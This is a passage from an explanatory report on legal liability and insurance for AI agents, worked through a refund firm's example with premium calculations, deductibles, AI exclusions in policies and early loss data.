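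Contracts also often exclude indirect losses, such as the savings the firm would lose if a regulator suspended the agent. Either party can also give an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses. Developers often promise to cover copyright claims over their models' output, while their business customers promise to cover claims that arise from how they use the product. If the defrauded customer somehow won $50,000 from the developer, the second kind of promise could require the refund firm to reimburse the developer.

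A cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent rare harms. Suppose making severe harms ten times rarer would cost the developer $100,000 a month and save the refund firm $450,000. A fully liable developer would do the work, but one protected by a cap would do it only if customers paid more for the better agent. Customers will struggle to tell whether it is better, because by the rule of three, showing that severe harms happen in fewer than one in a million cases takes about three million cases with no severe harm.

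Liability also can't make a defendant pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs the same agent on the same number of cases. If severe harms follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the earlier example, a quarter of the expected loss comes from the part of each harm above $1 million, which the start-up can't pay. Limiting each severe harm to $100,000 would prevent $225,000 of loss a month, but the start-up would have paid only about $98,000 of that. If the limit sent 5% of refunds to clerks, at a cost of $172,500 a month, the start-up would lose money by adopting it, even though the limit would prevent more loss than it costs.

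Several rules could help victims when a liable company can't pay. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the EU directive lets the victim collect the whole amount from either, which gives a developer a reason to care whether its customers are solvent. If neither can pay, member states may set up compensation schemes, but they don't have to. Lawmakers could also require operators to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers, though a policy that excluded AI would not help the victim.

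### Whether a low error rate amounts to reasonable care

Google said it would challenge the Munich ruling because most of its summaries are accurate and the errors were isolated, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). The refund firm would probably defend itself the same way, since its agent causes no severe harm in 99.999% of cases.

There is a good argument for accepting this defence. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, and a firm that replaces clerks who make ordinary errors in 2% of cases with an agent that makes them in 1% has halved the number of customers it harms. If courts make that firm pay more than it did before, other firms may keep using people who make more mistakes. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so discouraging their use could lead to more deaths. The Hangzhou court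 also warned that strict liability could hold back innovation.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, thinks a company should be liable for its AI as it would be for a human writer or employee, because firms would otherwise have an incentive to replace people with AI to escape liability. He also calculates that Google could be producing about 16,000 wrong AI summaries a second, since tests found mistakes in about 10% of them and Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes a summary on every search, so the real number is lower, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second would include many harmful errors.

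The comparison with human workers is harder to apply than either side suggests. Courts judge the particular act rather than the person's average record, so a driver who runs a red light after thirty clean years is still negligent. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' careless acts at work, even if they hired, trained and supervised them well. If a clerk gave a customer's bank details to a caller who had failed the security questions, the refund firm would have to pay, however well it had trained the clerk.

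An agent can't be careless in the legal sense, so a court has to examine either the firm's conduct or the agent's action itself. It could ask whether the firm took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent. The firm might then escape liability by showing that it had tested the agent on 98,000 cases and checked the riskiest ones, even though it would have had to pay if a clerk had made the same mistake. Alternatively, the court could ask whether a careful clerk would have done what the agent did. This rule protects victims equally well whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake, and it is probably fairer for work that people used to do.

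The clerk test is harsh on agents whose mistakes differ from people's. An agent might never misread a number at the end of a long shift but occasionally do something no clerk would. The firm would have to pay for all the strange mistakes and get no credit for the ordinary ones the agent avoided. This wouldn't change the refund firm's decision to deploy, because the firm saves $3.45 million a month after paying for every harm. The test could matter more where agents save less money and their main advantage is safety.

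In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. Under the Hand formula, no one is liable for harms that were too expensive to prevent, so the victims bear them. The case for strict liability is strongest here, because the refund firm keeps the savings from using the agent while some of its mistakes harm strangers.

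Even under negligence, an agent's average error rate bears only on whether the firm was reasonable to use the agent instead of clerks, not on whether it should have added another safeguard. If a five-cent check would have stopped the fraudster, the firm was negligent to leave it out, however rarely the agent fails.

The refund agent's average also looks much worse for severe harms. Even if staff checked the riskiest 10% of cases, severe harms would fall only to about 4.4 per million cases, more than four times the clerks' rate. A firm that relied on the agent's average would also have to prove it, which it couldn't do with a short trial run.

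The error rate for the kind of case that went wrong is more useful evidence of whether the firm took reasonable care. In the earlier example, the agent caused severe harm so often on refunds split with a gift card that sending all of those refunds to clerks would save money. If the fraudster had used such a refund, the firm would have little chance of showing that it was reasonable to let the agent handle it alone.

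## Pricing and buying insurance against agent errors

The refund firm will probably have to pay for many of the severe harms its agent causes, and its contract limits what it can recover from the developer. It can bear those losses itself or pay an insurer to take them on. Insurers charge more than the average loss, so insuring everything costs more in the long run than insuring nothing. Insurance is worth buying mainly for losses the firm couldn't survive.

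### How an insurer builds a premium

The agent causes about 120 severe harms a year at an average cost of $50,000. An insurer that covered all of them would expect to pay $6 million a year in claims. Its premium also has to cover brokers' commissions, staff and the cost of investigating claims, plus a profit and a charge for volatility, since the claims could come to far more than $6 million. Insurers often summarise these extras in a target loss ratio, the share of the premium that they plan to pay out in claims:

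premium = expected loss / target loss ratio

With a target of 60%, the premium is $10 million a year, or about $0.83 a case. The agent would then cost the firm $1.53 a case instead of $1.20, still a third of what clerks cost.

The share of the extra $4 million that covers volatility depends on how the harms arrive. Suppose the insurer sets aside enough money to survive a 1-in-200 year, and its investors want a 10% annual return on whatever it holds beyond the expected $6 million.

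| How severe harms happen | 1-in-200 year | Money held beyond the expected loss | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, $50,000 each | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| 100 at a time, $50,000 each | $20 million | $14 million | $1.4 million |
| Independently, heavy-tailed sizes | $38 million | $32 million | $3.2 million |

If loss sizes are heavy-tailed, the volatility charge alone uses up most of the $4 million, so the insurer would want more than $10 million. An insurer with many clients can hold much less for each, as long as their bad years don't coincide.

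### Deductibles and limits

Full cover makes little sense for a firm this size, because the firm could pay for most severe harms out of the money the agent saves. A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the firm, and a limit caps what the insurer pays. Suppose harm sizes are heavy-tailed, and the insurer pays only the part of each harm between $100,000 and $25 million.

| Part of each harm | Who pays | Expected cost per year | How often a harm reaches it |
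|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | Firm | $3.30 million | 120 times a year |
| $100,000 to $25 million | Insurer | $2.02 million | About 7 times a year |
| Above $25 million | Firm | $0.68 million | Once in about 147 years |

At the same 60% loss ratio, the premium would be about $3.4 million. The firm would still face the worst harms, which make up 11% of the long-run cost. Insuring the ordinary errors would waste money, since investigating a $30 claim costs more than paying it.

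A deductible can defeat the purpose of the policy when harms share a cause. Suppose the deductible is $100,000 per harm and a faulty update causes 100 harms of $50,000 each. The firm loses $5 million and the insurer pays nothing. Some liability policies contain a batch clause, which treats all losses from one cause as a single event. With that clause, the firm would pay $100,000 and the insurer $4.9 million. A firm that runs thousands of copies of one agent should probably care more about this clause than about the size of the limit.

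### How insurance changes the firm's behaviour

Insurance weakens a firm's reasons to prevent harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example, safeguards that kept every severe harm below $100,000 prevented $225,000 of losses a month. They cost $172,500 a month if they sent 5% of refunds to clerks, so an uninsured firm would adopt them. A fully insured firm with a fixed premium would pay the $172,500 and save nothing. If the firm had to pay 20% of every claim, the safeguards would still save it only $45,000 a month. It would have a financial reason to adopt them only if its share exceeded about 77%.

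The insurer can do better by offering a lower premium if the firm adopts the safeguards. The safeguards cut expected claims by 45%, so the premium could fall from $10 million to $5.5 million. The firm would save $4.5 million a year in premium and spend about $2.1 million on clerks. Both sides gain, provided the insurer can check that the payment software enforces the cap. The safeguards also replace some of the insurance, because once no single harm can exceed $100,000, the firm mostly needs cover for harms that arrive in batches.

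Insurers also worry about adverse selection, which happens when the riskiest firms are the most eager to buy. If an insurer charged every refund firm $10 million, a firm whose agent caused a third as many severe harms would expect only $2 million of claims and would probably not buy. The remaining clients would be riskier on average, and the insurer would have to raise its price. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, the firms most interested in AI cover tended to use generative AI heavily or to have already had a serious incident.

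The firm's advantage over the insurer may be smaller than this theory assumes, because even the firm would struggle to measure a severe-harm rate of 1 in 100,000. But the firm knows its payment limits, its volume of cases and how many harms it has already had, which the insurer can't see from outside.

### Why insurers lack a price

These premiums all assume that the insurer knows the harm rate. For cars or houses, it would estimate the rate from past claims. Actuaries (the statisticians who set premiums) have a classical rule that they need enough claims for the count to have a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its true average. For independent claims, this takes (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 90% chance.

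The refund firm would need about nine years to produce that many severe harms, which is longer than large language model agents have existed. With fewer claims, the insurer gives the firm's own record a partial weight, called its credibility:

Z = √(claims / 1,082)

After one year and 120 harms, Z, the weight given to the firm's own record, is about one-third. If the insurer had expected 80 harms a year based on similar firms, it would now estimate ⅓ × 120 + ⅔ × 80, or about 93 a year. The other two-thirds of the weight requires good data from similar firms, and insurers have almost none for AI agents.

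The 1,082-claim standard covers only the number of claims. To estimate their total cost to the same accuracy, actuaries multiply 1,082 by the average squared claim divided by the square of the average claim. This factor is about 48 for the heavy-tailed sizes above, even with each harm capped at $25 million. The insurer would therefore need about 52,000 claims, or more than 400 years of the firm's severe harms.

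The agent would also change many times in nine years. If the firm switched to a new model every six months, each version would produce about 60 severe harms, enough for a weight of only 24%. The insurer could give some weight to older versions too, but nobody knows how much an old model's record reveals about a new one. Insurers can't study some new models at all, because developers restrict access to their most capable ones. For that reason, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

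Correlated failures are the hardest problem because insurers normally offset the volatility of individual clients' claims by insuring many clients. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, collects $1 billion a year in premiums and expects to pay $600 million a year in claims. Each firm has a one-in-ten chance each month of a faulty update that costs $5 million. If the faulty updates are independent, annual claims should exceed about $740 million only once in 200 years. If all the firms use the same model and the same faulty updates hit them all, each update costs the insurer $500 million. Two or more in a year, which would happen in about a third of years, would use up all the premiums.

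Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A court ruling could also lead to many losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes RAND researchers' warning about a "legal shock", a ruling that suddenly makes a common practice grounds for lawsuits against many companies.

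The Geneva Association compared generative AI with nine long-standing criteria for an insurable risk and judged that it strains three most: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much the insurer knows compared with the client. To illustrate the problem with average loss, CSIS lists C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. These examples overstate the difficulty for a refund agent. Arup lost its money to deepfake fraud and Anthropic settled over pirated books in its training data, so neither case shows how large an agent's mistakes tend to be.

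Governments have stepped in before when correlated losses were too large for private insurers. Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool after IRA bombings in London, and the United States has backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI, though it concedes that the nuclear model fits poorly. A nuclear accident has an obvious source, whereas one faulty AI model could cause separate losses at thousands of firms.

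Developers face the same shortage of insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). So the refund firm can't assume that a developer's insurance would pay its claims if a failure hit every customer at once.

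### What ordinary policies cover in late 2026

Most business policies were written before firms used generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the form's definition includes any trained system that can create text, images or code, which would include an agent built on a language model. Even minor use of AI may trigger the exclusion. Rosanes points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could have a later claim on the whole project excluded.

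State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. By July 31, insurers had 2,369 generative AI exclusion filings in force, out of 4,078 across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted filings, not policies. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer may never do so. AIG, for example, obtained permission and says it has no current plans to use it. RAND found no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO wording.

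General liability policies mainly cover physical injury, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation. Exclusions in these policies therefore matter most to firms whose agents control machinery or advise on medical care. A refund agent mostly causes financial harm, so its firm would look to professional liability (errors and omissions) cover, which pays when a firm's mistakes cost its clients money.

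Sources disagree on how common AI exclusions are. According to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*, professional liability, cyber and directors' policies have none. But Insurance Journal (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for professional liability, directors' and fiduciary policies, and Rosanes lists professional liability among the types of insurance for which exclusions have been filed. Such exclusions are probably still uncommon in these policies, but the firm would have to check its own at each renewal. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the firm could lose its cover if a customer merely claimed that AI had caused a loss.

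The insurance industry is divided about AI exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, argues in Insurance Journal that insurers unable to exclude a new risk might refuse to insure the client at all. The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by finding cover for clients, so they have reason to oppose exclusions.

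Cyber insurers are mostly rewriting their terms instead. Their policies usually pay after a security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause a similar loss without an attacker, using access its operator deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that Beazley, QBE and MSIG are reviewing their wording for this reason. QBE says it will keep paying when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley says it is developing new cover. Some industry executives are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many clients at once. Insurers may also decide that a loss is not a cyber loss if the agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision.

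For the refund firm, this could mean that a cyber insurer pays when a hacker steals customers' bank details through the agent but refuses when the agent on its own emails them to the wrong person. CSIS notes that a policy that defines "users" as employees and contractors may also not cover what an agent does.

RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, those that expressly cover it, and those whose policies don't mention it. It inferred by elimination that the last group is the largest. A researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition thinks that professional liability policies may pay for some wrong chatbot answers (IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*). But a firm relying on such a policy would learn whether it was insured only after a loss, and perhaps only after suing its insurer. AIUC, a start-up that sells AI cover, estimates that over 90% of insurers'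 exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI, and that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). Both figures help AIUC's sales, and nobody has enough claims data to check them.

A firm with several good policies can still have gaps between them. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report in which the insurer AXA XL names four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that costs somebody else money, and an outage at an AI provider. AXA XL says each involves different policies but doesn't say which would pay. For the refund firm, the likely candidates are crime, cyber, professional liability and business interruption cover. If insurers narrow each one separately, an agent's mistake could end up covered by none of them.

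### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell insurance that names AI as the insured risk. CSIS and Hinton describe most of the terms below, and Armilla AI (2026) published its own terms.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Results worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and client agree on the measure for a particular use |
| Armilla AI | Wrong outputs, leaked data, and agents' wrong decisions or misuse of tools | Up to $25 million per organisation; independent certification with each policy |
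| AIUC | AI failures | Up to $50 million per client |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large firms; claims have to arrive during the policy period |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, rights to use data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions | Doesn't cover wrong outputs in general |

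AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy would not help the refund firm, which uses somebody else's model. Munich Re's approach suits the firm's ordinary errors. Suppose the insurer paid $30 for every ordinary error beyond 12,000 a month. The count usually stays within 200 of 10,000, so chance alone would almost never push it past 12,000. If a fault doubled the error rate, the firm would receive $240,000 a month. The same design would work badly for severe harms, because ten a month is too few to tell a worse agent from bad luck.

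Armilla's list of covered agent failures most closely matches the refund firm's severe harms. But the list comes from a sales announcement, and the policy's exclusions determine which of those failures the insurer would pay for.

Published prices are scarce. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The refund firm should be suspicious of a premium in that range. A policy covering losses between $100,000 and $25 million per harm would pay out about $2 million in an average year, so an insurer charging $500,000 would lose money unless the policy excluded most of the harms or the firm were much safer than it thinks. Most buyers at these prices are presumably much smaller or use AI for less risky work.

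A small operator has more use for these policies. With 10,000 cases a month, the same agent would save about $414,000 a year and cause about 1.2 severe harms, at an expected cost of $60,000. Insurance at a 60% loss ratio would cost about $100,000, leaving most of the saving. Without insurance, a single $1 million harm would exceed two years of savings.

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The large refund firm is an exception, because it would save an average of $41.4 million a year even without insurance. The argument is stronger for small firms, and for suppliers whose business customers demand proof of insurance before signing a contract.

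### The first loss history

RAND also assembled the closest thing to a claims history for generative AI. Its researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson drew the 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits mentioned earlier from two public databases. Firms that only deploy AI barely appear in these cases. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

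Removing misinformation and deepfakes leaves 114 incidents. The refund firm alone expects 120 severe harms a year, so reporting them all would more than double that count within a year. Public databases probably miss most mistakes by office agents because those mistakes rarely make the news.

Insurers' own records may undercount AI losses too. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reported that AI ranks as the second-biggest business risk in Allianz's annual survey but isn't among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Allianz, which sells insurance, says that insurers file many AI losses under cyber, directors' or product liability and that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, but insurers would also see few AI claims if AI losses were still rare.

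The RAND data can help an insurer decide what to cover. An insurer selling to developers can see that copyright is the main source of lawsuits, and a crime insurer can see that deepfakes deserve attention. But neither can calculate a premium from the data, which don't include the number of tasks or the cost of each incident. Insurers could price coverage for Waymo's cars much more confidently because Swiss Re had data on both claims and miles driven.

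Totals also vary by source. Gallagher Re and Testudo, which sells AI cover, count more than 700 generative AI lawsuits, nearly three times RAND's number (Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026)). Patent and copyright cases make up only 23% in a Gallagher breakdown that Insurance Journal quotes, compared with 60% for RAND's broader category. Gallagher's best-known figure, a 978% rise in lawsuits from 2021 to 2025, starts from a year in which few firms used generative AI, so it shows almost nothing about the risk per user.

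For now, an insurer that wants to price insurance for refund agents would learn more from the firm's logs. Because these logs record every case, including the ones that went well, ten firms that shared anonymous logs could give insurers a harm rate within a year. CSIS recommends a national AI incident database for a similar reason. The database would help most if operators also reported how many tasks their agents performed.

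### Whether insurers will make agents safer

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes became the basis for local building laws. Some hope AI insurers will likewise demand good practices, reward them with lower premiums and turn them into standards. Beazley's underwriters, who decide which clients to accept, already ask how clients govern their AI, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

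Trout (2026) makes the general case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining, and AIUC didn't fund it.

The record of cyber insurance is the main reason to doubt that insurance will make AI agents safer. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance largely failed to make clients more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and rarely held clients to their answers. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance the criminals. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had a shared record of incidents or a way to verify clients' security, and that AI insurers could build both from the start. That is possible, but cyber insurers sold a successful product for two decades without needing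 either.

*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did. The prediction about growth may well be right, but if AI insurance closely copies cyber insurance, it could become easy to buy without making agents much safer.

Heavy-tailed losses could push AI insurers the same way. In the earlier example, losses were below the long-run average in about four years out of five, so an insurer that skipped inspections and undercharged would usually look profitable. More careful competitors would lose clients to it for years before large losses showed that their caution was justified.

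Insurers can reward safeguards more easily than reliability. Halving the refund agent's severe-harm rate would justify cutting a $10 million premium to $5 million, but showing that the rate is below 1 in 200,000 takes 600,000 cases without severe harm. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the payment software refuses large refunds, whether payments wait a day and whether the stop switch works. Insurers are likely to push firms towards payment caps and holds long before they can reward a developer for cutting an agent's error rate tenfold.

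Insurers' influence would matter most at firms too small to pay for the worst harm they could cause, because liability alone gives those firms too little reason to adopt safeguards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If lawmakers extended that rule to firms that run agents, even a start-up with $1 million in assets would have to pay premiums based on the harm it might cause others, and an insurer could inspect its safeguards and charge it less for having them.
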